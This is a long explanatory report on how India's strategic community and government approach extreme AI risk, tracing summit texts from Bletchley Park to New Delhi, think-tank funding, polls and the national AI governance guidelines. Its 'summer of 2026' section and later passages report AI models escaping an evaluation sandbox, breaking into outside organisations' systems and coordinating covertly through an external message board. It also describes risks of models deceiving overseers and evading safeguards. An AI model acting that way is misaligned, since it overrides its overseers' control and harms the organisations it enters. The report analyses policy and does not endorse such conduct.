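# How India's strategic community views catastrophic and existential AI risk

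## India's strategic community and the AI risks it debates

India's strategic community is the loose circle of serving and former officials, diplomats, soldiers, think-tank scholars, newspaper columnists and technology leaders who shape the country's debate on security and foreign policy. For years most of them discussed artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool of development and a field in which India had to catch up. Patralekha Chatterjee, a columnist for The Free Press Journal, lists the usual topics as computing power, data centres, Indian-language models and start-ups. In 2026, she writes, a less comfortable conversation began about warnings that advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control.

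Indians who respond to warnings of catastrophic AI risk interpret them in three main ways. Some think the danger is real and would harm India along with everyone else. Others see the warnings as a concern of rich countries, which have time for such worries because they already have the clinics, schools and jobs that India hopes AI will help it provide. Still others suspect the warnings are a pretext that leading AI companies and states can use to shut out those behind them.

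One person can hold more than one of these views, because they answer different questions: whether the danger exists, how high it ranks among India's problems, and whom the warnings benefit. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, wants a temporary halt to the most advanced AI development but insists that it must not preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, concede that the industry's leaders may have selfish reasons for their alarm but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) leans towards the second view. It argues that wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern for India, which is not yet pushing the limits of the technology.

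### What the risk terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these models. Figures in Sundeep Waslekar's 2025 essay *India's AI Gambit* indicate the gap between them and India's own. He proposed a worldwide limit of 10^28 FLOP on the training of any model. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale.) By his estimate, that limit was well above what GPT-5 was likely to need and 100,000 times what Indian language models used, which implies about 10^23 FLOP for the Indian models.

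Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to sudden harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control. Waslekar's example is an AI system that designed 40,000 toxic compounds in six hours, including VX, the most lethal nerve agent known. The system produced only designs, and the catastrophe would come if someone made the substance and released it in a city.

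Existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Jacob Coxon warned of extinction when he resigned from the American company Anthropic in September 2026. A permanent loss of control could happen without anyone dying, for example if AI systems ran the armies and factories and no government could ever take these back. "Extreme risk" here means catastrophic and existential risk together.

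Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It can be small and brief, for example if a model breaks out of a sealed test and enters another company's computers but engineers shut it down the same week. Much of what Indian officials call AI risk, such as deepfakes and financial fraud, falls outside all of these terms.

### The summer of 2026

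Small losses of control of that kind happened in 2026, and the companies responsible reported them. In July, as MK recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated evaluation and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. On 11 September Reuters reported that two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that pursue goals, make decisions and use tools with little human intervention, had also attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Anthropic's three cases amount to about one in 47,000 runs, which is rare but only modestly reassuring when a single company does so many. MK bases his argument on the repetition of such failures and gives little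 weight to forecasts of extinction.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued in September that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In India, people who had attributed the warnings to activists now had to explain why the industry's own chiefs repeated them, while those who suspected a pretext could reply that these executives had a lead to protect.

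That suspicion has a history. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members from acquiring such weapons. In 2025, Waslekar called his proposed ceiling an inverse NPT, one that would restrain a handful of ambitious companies and leave countries like India room to catch up.

### Who takes part in the debate

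The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads the government's work on AI and oversees the IndiaAI Mission, the state programme that supports computing capacity and Indian models. The Ministry of External Affairs handles AI diplomacy, including the summits that ran from Bletchley Park in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026. According to a Carnegie Endowment podcast, discussion at these summits shifted from existential risk to economic opportunity. A remark from one ministry need not reflect the thinking of the other.

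Think tanks supply much of the written argument. Their ties to the state and to donors vary a good deal, as does the ease of checking them:

- The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), founded in 1965, is the closest to the government. According to MP-IDSA's *Right to Information Act 2005* (2026), a disclosure under India's transparency law, it draws its budget as a lump-sum grant from the Ministry of Defence. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, is its president, and the foreign and defence secretaries sit on its executive council. The institute describes itself as autonomous and non-partisan.
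- The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) relies heavily on one company. The Observer Research Foundation publishes its domestic donations, which came to about 370 million rupees between April 2024 and March 2025. Reliance Industries, the energy and telecoms conglomerate, gave 225 million of that, or 61 per cent, as core funding. The Ministry of External Affairs gave about 4 per cent, for projects. Facebook's Indian company paid for a project in the same year, and Google, Microsoft and Apple did so in earlier ones. The list leaves out foreign gifts.
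- Carnegie India belongs to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) credited the centre's creation to a committee of Indian and international donors, with a former Indian cabinet secretary and a former American ambassador as its chairmen. Carnegie India hosts a yearly Global Technology Summit with the Ministry of External Affairs. Its appeal for support names no donors.
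- NatStrat is a small Delhi centre for strategic research, and it was a co-publisher of Waslekar's essay. In NatStrat's *Who We Are* it calls itself independent and not-for-profit and gives no source of funds. The official tie is a personal one. Its convenor, according to NatStrat's *Pankaj Saran*, was deputy national security adviser from 2018 to 2021 and is a member of the National Security Advisory Board.
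- The Vivekananda International Foundation began, according to Vivekananda International Foundation's *About Us*, as a joint effort of security experts, diplomats and philanthropists under the aegis of the Vivekananda Kendra, a Hindu service organisation. Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, was its founding director, as reported in The Caravan's *How Ties With The Think Tanks Vivekananda International Foundation and India Foundation* (2017), which also describes close ties to leaders of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party.
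- The Takshashila Institution trains people in public policy and publishes research on it. Takshashila Institution's *Welcome to Takshashila* presents it as independent, non-partisan and non-profit, with no mention of who pays.
- The Strategic Foresight Group is Waslekar's own think tank, which he founded in 2002. Its business is mostly conflict mediation, and he is currently facilitating a dialogue on nuclear risk among the permanent members of the UN Security Council. His published biography gives no funder.

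A grant from the defence ministry makes an institute less likely to attack the government's position directly, and money from a company with its own AI plans is relevant when an author argues against restraints on industry. This funding doesn't show that any particular scholar writes what funders want. Personal ties may matter more than the money. Doval and Saran have both worked on national security at the top of government, and ministry officials read what their colleagues' institutes publish.

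Retired diplomats link the state and the press. Saran, for example, sits on an official advisory board and comments regularly in public. AI researchers and founders of technology companies understand how AI systems work, and the founders also have a commercial interest in how the government regulates the technology. Waslekar complained in 2025 that policymakers and technology leaders had largely avoided the debate on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) and had kept to productivity and social welfare.

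### How far a statement commits India

A declaration that India has signed is the best evidence of its policy, because officials clear the wording and other governments can quote it back at them. However, such texts are often not legally binding, and another delegation may have supplied a phrase about risk. In September 2026 India hosted a summit of BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to MK, the leaders' declaration recognised the risks of AI but proposed no restraint on frontier AI development. It therefore commits India to very little on extreme risk.

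A named official's remark counts for less because it comes from one ministry on one day, though others can hold the speaker to it. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, called AI a double-edged sword as the laboratories' warnings were spreading. According to The Free Press Journal, she named cyberattacks, fraud, the manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections, all of which are things people do with AI. Her remark is good evidence that she worries about misuse but weak evidence that she worries about loss of control.

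A remark from an unnamed ministry source does not commit anyone, and the ministry can disown it the next day. The source may know exactly what the ministry is planning or may be testing an idea to see who objects, and readers cannot tell whether the source is a senior or junior official.

A newspaper column or think-tank paper represents only its author's views, even when the author once held high office. Columns can also mislead readers about basic facts. Waslekar wrote in 2025 that India had established an AI Safety Institute, but Prashant Mali, a technology lawyer in Mumbai, told Chatterjee that as late as 29 July 2026 the government was still describing the institute as being set up. Mali's account is itself second-hand, so the ministry's own statement should settle the question.

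### What surveys measure

No known survey measures how many Indian officials, scholars or technologists hold each of the three views. Claims about what "most" of the strategic community thinks are therefore inferences from what its members publish, and people who publish on AI risk probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

Pollsters have often asked the Indian public about AI, but seldom about extreme risk. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 19 per cent of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with half of Americans. Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* covers a Pew survey conducted between February and May 2026. In it, 29 per cent of Indian adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with a median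 of 46 per cent across the countries surveyed. Another 35 per cent of Indians were unsure.

These figures fit the idea that AI risk is a rich country's worry, but they could also reflect low awareness of AI. In the same survey, 39 per cent of Indians had heard or read nothing about AI and only 13 per cent had heard a lot. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* ranks India 34th of 37 countries on that share and raises the possibility that people in poorer countries worry less because they know less. It cites the United States, where awareness of AI rose between 2022 and 2026 while the share of people who were concerned went from 38 to 52 per cent. But a trend in one rich country is weak evidence for predicting Indian opinion, and Americans have had other reasons to turn against AI.

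Survey results also depend on who is asked. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports a survey by the market research firm Forrester in which 45 per cent of people in India's big cities saw AI as a serious threat to society, compared with 36 per cent in Australia and 28 per cent in Singapore. About 95 per cent of the urban Indians surveyed knew about AI, but awareness does not always bring fear. Ipsos (2026), whose report on India describes well-off consumers who are used to digital services, found more excitement than anxiety. GZERO Media (2026) also places India among the countries where people most expect AI to improve society. English-language columnists and technology founders live among the urban, connected Indians whom Forrester and Ipsos surveyed, so neither Pew's low national level of concern nor Forrester's high urban one is a safe guide to their views.

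Two polls come closer to extreme risk. The poll behind *Existential threats*, by The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, included 2,106 Indians in August 2024 and covered AI alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. An older Ipsos poll addressed loss of control directly, asking 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. On average, 27 per cent said it was, and the World Economic Forum (2023) names India among the countries where the share was significantly higher. The question is loose, since "problems" might mean anything from a crashed website to a war.

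## What India has signed and said, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

India has signed a text at each of the four global AI summits that governments have held since November 2023. The 2023 and 2024 texts contain explicit warnings about catastrophe or about AI systems that evade human oversight. The text from the February 2026 summit, which India hosted in New Delhi, contains neither. None of the four texts is legally binding, so India's signatures mainly show which statements about risk its officials would accept in public, and when.

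### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said this harm might come from intentional misuse, which worried them most in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. The declaration does not mention human extinction.

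India and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies that could differ with national circumstances. They said that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, though nobody in India was developing it at the time.

The declaration also included much that a developing country would want. Its signatories welcomed policies to help poorer countries build AI capacity and favoured proportionate, pro-innovation regulation. India may have signed mainly for those passages, but the published text records no reservation by any country, so India also accepted the sentence about catastrophic harm.

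### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced two government texts a day apart, and reading only the first can give the wrong impression of India's position. On 21 May, leaders representing the European Union and ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, lists India as a notable omission from that group, along with China, Russia, South Africa and Brazil.

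On 22 May, however, ministers from 27 countries, including India but not China, and a representative of the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It is the most specific government statement on extreme risk from any of the four summits. The Carnegie India collection's table comparing the summits covers only the leaders' declaration, so readers could wrongly conclude that India had stepped back from the safety agenda in 2024.

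The ministers described two severe risks in some detail. The first was that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The second, which matches loss of control in almost every detail, was that a model might be able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

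They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, meaning the points at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The statement required little of India. Each government accepted a growing role in promoting outside tests of frontier models developed in its own jurisdiction, and India had no such models. Countries were to cooperate through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that suited India, which had no safety institute of its own. The statement lists countries but not ministers, so it does not show which Indian official agreed to it or how closely anyone in Delhi had examined it. Even so, it is the strongest evidence that India has officially recognised loss of control as a risk worth acting on.

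### Paris, February 2025

India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on Sunil Abraham's website. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accuses the French president, Emmanuel Macron, of throwing out the safety focus of the earlier meetings. Ministers in Seoul had set the Paris summit as the deadline for their proposals on severe-risk thresholds. According to Singh and colleagues, the statement that leaders issued in Paris instead concerned sustainability, human rights and inclusion.

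India and China endorsed the AI Action Summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, quotes the statement's aim of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety was now one of seven stated qualities. *AI Action Summit*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, noted that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks.

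At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of AI "for good and for all". According to The Tribune, he called the loss of jobs "AI's most-feared disruption" and reassured his audience that technology does not make work disappear, provided countries invest in skills. He was describing what people fear, which may not be what he considers most dangerous. Still, the summits had begun with catastrophic risk, and he chose to address the fear of unemployment. He also announced that India would host the next summit and centre it on the priorities of developing economies.

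### How India built the New Delhi agenda

MeitY organised the New Delhi summit through the IndiaAI Mission. The organisers set three themes, called sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven working groups, called chakras. The groups worked from October 2025 to January 2026. Each had an Indian chair, and most had partner countries. The table combines the list of chairs on Sunil Abraham's website with the text of the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

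| Working group | Indian co-chair | Partner countries | Result in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Head of the technical education council | Philippines, Rwanda | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Secretary for disability affairs | Switzerland, Nigeria | Platform for exchanging good practice |
| Safe and trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
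| Science | Principal scientific adviser | None listed | Network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Secretary, power ministry | France | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |
| Democratising AI resources | Secretary, statistics ministry | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic development and social good | Senior adviser, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons |

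Safety was the whole agenda at Bletchley, but in New Delhi it was assigned to one of seven groups. That group met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025, alongside a public conference on the same theme. Before the summit, Transformer reported that the group was working on two products: a shared collection of tools for evaluating AI systems and reducing bias, and a "global governance framework for AI", about which few details were available. Of the two, only the collection of tools appeared in the declaration.

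The group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues say that the group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a repository to help countries of the Global South test and deploy AI. This is probably the platform that the declaration calls the Trusted AI Commons, in which case the word "Safety" was dropped from its name too.

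### What the New Delhi declaration contains

Most of the declaration is about access to AI and its use. Its signatories endorse affordable computing, open-source applications, AI in public services and scientific research, training for workers and officials, and lower energy use. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the usual verbs are "recognize" and "take note of", which do not commit governments to act.

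In two short paragraphs on security, the signatories call secure and robust AI the foundation of public trust and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. They do not specify what AI needs securing against. The language had changed considerably since Bletchley, where governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important.

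Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Their Bletchley count includes "safe" as well as "safety". The New Delhi count is correct, since neither word appears in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. That text also doesn't contain "risk", "harm" or "frontier".

The figure for Seoul is more misleading, since it comes from the leaders' declaration, which India did not join. The ministerial statement that India did join uses "safety" more than 20 times. In the texts India signed, then, the language of safety grew stronger between 2023 and 2024 and declined afterwards. Such counts are crude (one of these uses is in the phrase "social safety nets"), and officials can discuss many of the same dangers as matters of security, but loss of control disappeared altogether. In the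 Carnegie India collection, Tejas Bharadwaj argues that India broadened the earlier focus to include security. That is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley declaration, which had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

A draft dated 10 February, which circulated among EU governments as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. Its security section is the same word for word, so nobody removed the word "safety" in last-minute bargaining. The draft is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, but it isn't known whether any earlier version included "safety".

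The wording may have been a concession to get the United States and Britain to sign. The two had turned down the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought it did too little about national security, and the American vice-president wanted more talk of opportunity and less regulation. Both governments later dropped "Safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Both could accept voluntary measures for "secure" AI, even though Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". This explanation fits the dates, but there is no direct evidence for it, and the Indian organisers gave a different account, discussed below.

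### Who endorsed it

Sources give 88, 91 or 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, and each figure was probably right when it first appeared. On 20 February, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Time). The next evening, the government broadcaster, News On AIR, gave a total of 88 countries and international organisations (*India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). More then joined, according to an official notice from NeGD, *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Vikaspedia, a government-backed information portal, gives 91.

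The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs published has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bharadwaj's essay gives "ninety-two countries, the EU, and" the agricultural fund, which counts the two organisations twice.

The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi text. Pakistan and South Africa did not, and neither did Nigeria, although it was a partner country in one of the working groups. Of the 28 countries that accepted the warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not repeat the warning. Most of the newcomers had never taken a position on the subject at these summits, so the presence of so many rivals does not by itself explain the omission. The governments that had agreed on the warning in 2023, including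 India, did not insist on repeating it.

### What the companies promised, and what they left out

India obtained a separate set of pledges from the industry. Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI. According to Singh and colleagues, the signatories undertook to do two things:

- They would analyse how people actually use their AI systems and publish the findings in anonymous, aggregated form, so that policymakers could see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
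- They would improve the testing of their systems across languages and cultures, especially languages that AI serves poorly at present.

Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the summit's lead organisers, had wanted something stronger on usage data. Before the summit he told Transformer that companies should make the data available to "sovereign governments", which could then use it to plan how to retrain workers. Published summaries let the companies decide what others see. Singh's aim is consistent with Modi's speech in Paris, where job losses were the fear he addressed.

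The pledge on languages has some connection with safety. In Seoul, ministers had asked for testing methods that took account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and India has an obvious interest in whether a model behaves as well in Indian languages as in English. But testing whether a chatbot works in Marathi does not measure whether it can help someone make a nerve agent.

The earlier company pledges dealt with that directly. At Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, they agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The New Delhi commitments contain no equivalent, and Perrigo found no overt mention in them of the earlier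 summits' work on risk.

IAPS calls this a retreat, though it concedes that the Seoul pledges have had limited effect because several signatories never published the safety frameworks they had promised. The New Delhi commitments do not cancel those pledges. A host that cared about extreme risk could have used the summit to ask the companies why they had not kept them, but as far as the published results show, India did not.

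### Vaishnaw's foreword

In the same month Vaishnaw wrote a short foreword to a very different text, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on frontier AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The other two forewords are by the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a British minister. The report has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. India nominated a member of the panel that commented on the drafts.

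Vaishnaw wrote that as AI systems grow more capable, "safety and security remain critical priorities". He highlighted three practical approaches from the report that he said could reduce high-impact failures: model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments.

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could do serious harm, for instance by giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Under an if-then commitment, a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something close to this in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

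He also called global risk management frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence, and wanted those gaps addressed "alongside innovation". The rest of the foreword is closer in spirit to the declaration. He wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data was also essential.

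The two texts don't contradict each other. Nothing in the declaration denies that thresholds are useful, and Vaishnaw did not ask for a treaty. The foreword is also one minister's introduction to a scientific review, whereas officials from dozens of governments had to accept every line of the declaration. Vaishnaw wrote only that the report "highlights" thresholds and if-then commitments, not that India would adopt them or press others to.

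A difference of audience is only part of the explanation, though. Thresholds were not new to Indian officials, who had joined a statement promising to identify them less than two years before. Vaishnaw's own ministry organised the summit. His foreword claimed for India, as host, "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts", and the summit was the obvious place to exercise it. The only part of the foreword's technical agenda that survives in the declaration is a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. The foreword is good evidence that MeitY understood the case for managing extreme risk and had no objection to it, but the declaration is better evidence of where the Indian government chose to direct its diplomatic effort.

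### The organisers and their critics

Vaishnaw's speeches early in 2026 followed the same order of priorities. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, he emphasised large-scale diffusion, economic viability and "techno-legal" governance, which uses both technical tools and law to keep AI in check. He also addressed safety. A government notice from the same week, NeGD's *India to Showcase AI Impact, Sovereign Models and Safety Frameworks*, advertised safety as part of what India would show the world.

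At the summit, Vaishnaw called for collective efforts to mitigate AI risks and said that human safety and dignity must remain central (Business Today, 2026). These terms are general enough to cover both deepfakes and bioweapons. In his speech, Modi set out a vision for AI called MANAV, an acronym that is also the Hindi word for "human". IAPS singles out the part on national sovereignty and the principle that data belongs to those who generate it.

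In an interview with Transformer, Abhishek Singh gave the fullest official explanation for the change of emphasis. He said that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table", but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". The risks were still there, he said, but "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". When the interviewer complained that the agenda lacked focus, he called it "quite wide and comprehensive". S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, gave a separate reason for the summit's size. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), he told the institution's delegates that opening the summit to the public was a deliberate effort to democratise a meeting that had begun behind closed doors.

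Abhishek Singh's argument from experience is weak. Most people who fear a disaster expect it from models more capable than today's, so two years without one is little evidence against the danger. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his minister's foreword, which treats the significant gaps in the evidence as a reason for more work. The same article in Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. The interview predates the Hugging Face breach by five months.

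His claim that the conversation had moved on is a fair description of other governments, and the Paris summit is the best example. But India co-chaired that summit and hosted the one in New Delhi, so its officials had helped change the conversation.

The critics disagree about what India did wrong. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven working groups would dilute the work begun at Bletchley. Amber Sinha, an Indian technology policy researcher, was harsher, describing the event in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) as a trade fair for attracting private investment into Indian AI. He considered the government's AI governance guidelines about as light as regulation can be, and took them as a sign that it gave risks to people a very low priority. His complaint is mostly about rights, privacy and the power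 of large companies, so another summit like Bletchley would probably not have satisfied him either.

Carnegie India's scholars viewed the summit more favourably. Nidhi Singh thinks it established that governments can legitimately organise international cooperation around spreading AI to the poorest users, without first settling the questions of safety. Carnegie India was a partner in one of the working groups, as disclosed in the collection.

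Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, doubts that a summit of this kind could have dealt with extreme risk at all. She asked Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss the national-security side of its models with a country that does not build them. She and her co-authors have proposed splitting the process, so that a small group of leading countries and companies handles the safety of advanced AI while a wider group works on its public benefits. Governments might find that efficient, but it would probably leave India in the wider group while others set the thresholds that its ministers had agreed in Seoul to help identify.

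## What Indian institutions and researchers count as AI safety

In the Indian government's domestic documents, "AI safety" mostly refers to harms that Indians already know, such as deepfakes, biased lending and leaked personal data. The government's official list of risks includes loss of control, but little government-funded research addresses it.

### The risk categories in the Governance Guidelines

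MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) on 5 November 2025. They are the government's fullest statement of how it plans to handle AI, though they have no legal force. A committee of officials, academics, technology entrepreneurs and a lawyer wrote them. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the committee and later co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI.

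The committee sorted AI risks into six categories. Shorter lists appear in the ten-point overview near the front of the Guidelines and in a December 2025 release from the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office.

| Category in the Guidelines | The committee's examples | In the overview? | In the press release's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Deepfakes, poisoned models and data, attacks on critical infrastructure | Yes | No |
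| Bias and discrimination | Hiring decisions based on inaccurate data | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency failures | Personal data used without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration, geopolitical instability | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | No | No |
| National security | Disinformation, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | No |

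Loss of control is the only category missing from both shorter lists. The press office's list suggests which risks officials thought the public should hear about, but it was offered only as examples, so leaving out loss of control doesn't amount to denying the risk.

None of the categories, not even national security, mentions chemical or biological weapons, although help with making them was the first severe risk that ministers, including India's, had described in Seoul eighteen months earlier.

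### What follows from listing loss of control

The committee gave loss of control a short section. It wanted people at critical decision points who could review or override an AI system before it did harm. For systems that work too fast for this, such as those that trade shares at high speed, it suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. It also suggested regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors.

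These remedies suit a system that malfunctions inside a bank or a power grid, where the operator can see the problem and wants to stop it. They would help less against a model that hides its behaviour from its overseer, which is what the ministers in Seoul had worried about. Elsewhere the committee came closer to that case, warning that advanced systems might create covert protocols or collaborate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". To deal with such coordination, it again proposed monitoring, audit trails and human checks. Eight months after the warning, something similar happened in the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's agents worked together through an external message board, as Shinde reported in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (2026).

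Only one of the six recommendations that close the chapter on risk, the one on loss of control, begins with "require". The others ask the government to encourage, guide or develop something. But it isn't clear who would impose this requirement. The committee saw no need at this stage for a separate AI law, and it advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. India's central bank could insist on human oversight of trading or lending systems, for example, but nobody has the equivalent job for a general-purpose model.

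That gap exists because the committee openly chose to govern the applications of AI through each sector's regulators and leave the underlying technology alone. This works reasonably well for a biased loan model, because the harm occurs where the lender uses it. But extreme risk comes largely from the capabilities of the underlying model, and it can arise before anyone has deployed the model, as in the Hugging Face breach, which began in an evaluation.

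The committee's standard of evidence has a similar effect. It wanted an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm" from a national database of AI incidents, and it told regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life and livelihood. Such a database will quickly fill with cases of fraud and discrimination, but it won't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet. It could include near misses if companies abroad reported them and Indian officials chose to record them.

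The committee made some allowance for this by recommending scenario planning and simulation exercises, and its long-term plan includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities". It also noted that some experts expect AI to outperform people in scientific research and other fields within a decade, and asked what that would mean for governance. Its general answer was to balance progress against risk and, other things being equal, to put responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint".

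### The AI Safety Institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, should fill some of these gaps. Under the plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute as a hub, and universities, research centres and companies would join as spokes and take on projects. This would make it closer to a research network than to a laboratory with its own large staff.

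Ravindran's committee suggested that the institute should test AI systems, draft standards, study emerging risks, train officials and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. The forecasting research it proposed would cover online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition. Sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement. None of the proposed functions would let the institute compel a developer to hand over a model for testing, which is a significant limit because most people in India use models built abroad.

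Whether the institute exists yet is surprisingly hard to establish, because the government's own statements conflict:

- In November 2025 Krishnan of MeitY wrote in his foreword to the Guidelines that the IndiaAI Mission "has instituted" it.
- Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reproduces a government release, issued after the February 2026 summit, in which the institute "is being established".
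- According to a summary for civil service candidates, Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a release of 27 July 2026 described it as already set up.
- On 7 October 2026, as reported by Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that it would fund more safety projects once the institute had been formally constituted.

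Shrivastava's remark deserves the most weight because it is the most recent and he helps run the programme that is building the institute. It is consistent with the Hindustan Times column *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, which notes that the ministry advertised for a director only in May 2026. Most likely, the government has announced an institute and is funding the kind of research it would do, but has not yet formally created it.

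Other parts of the plan moved faster. According to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), the ministry set up an inter-ministerial coordinating group in April 2026, along with an expert committee to advise on technology and policy. Ravindran's committee had proposed calling the coordinating group the AI Governance Group, but the ministry named it the AI Governance and Economic Group.

### What the safety projects study

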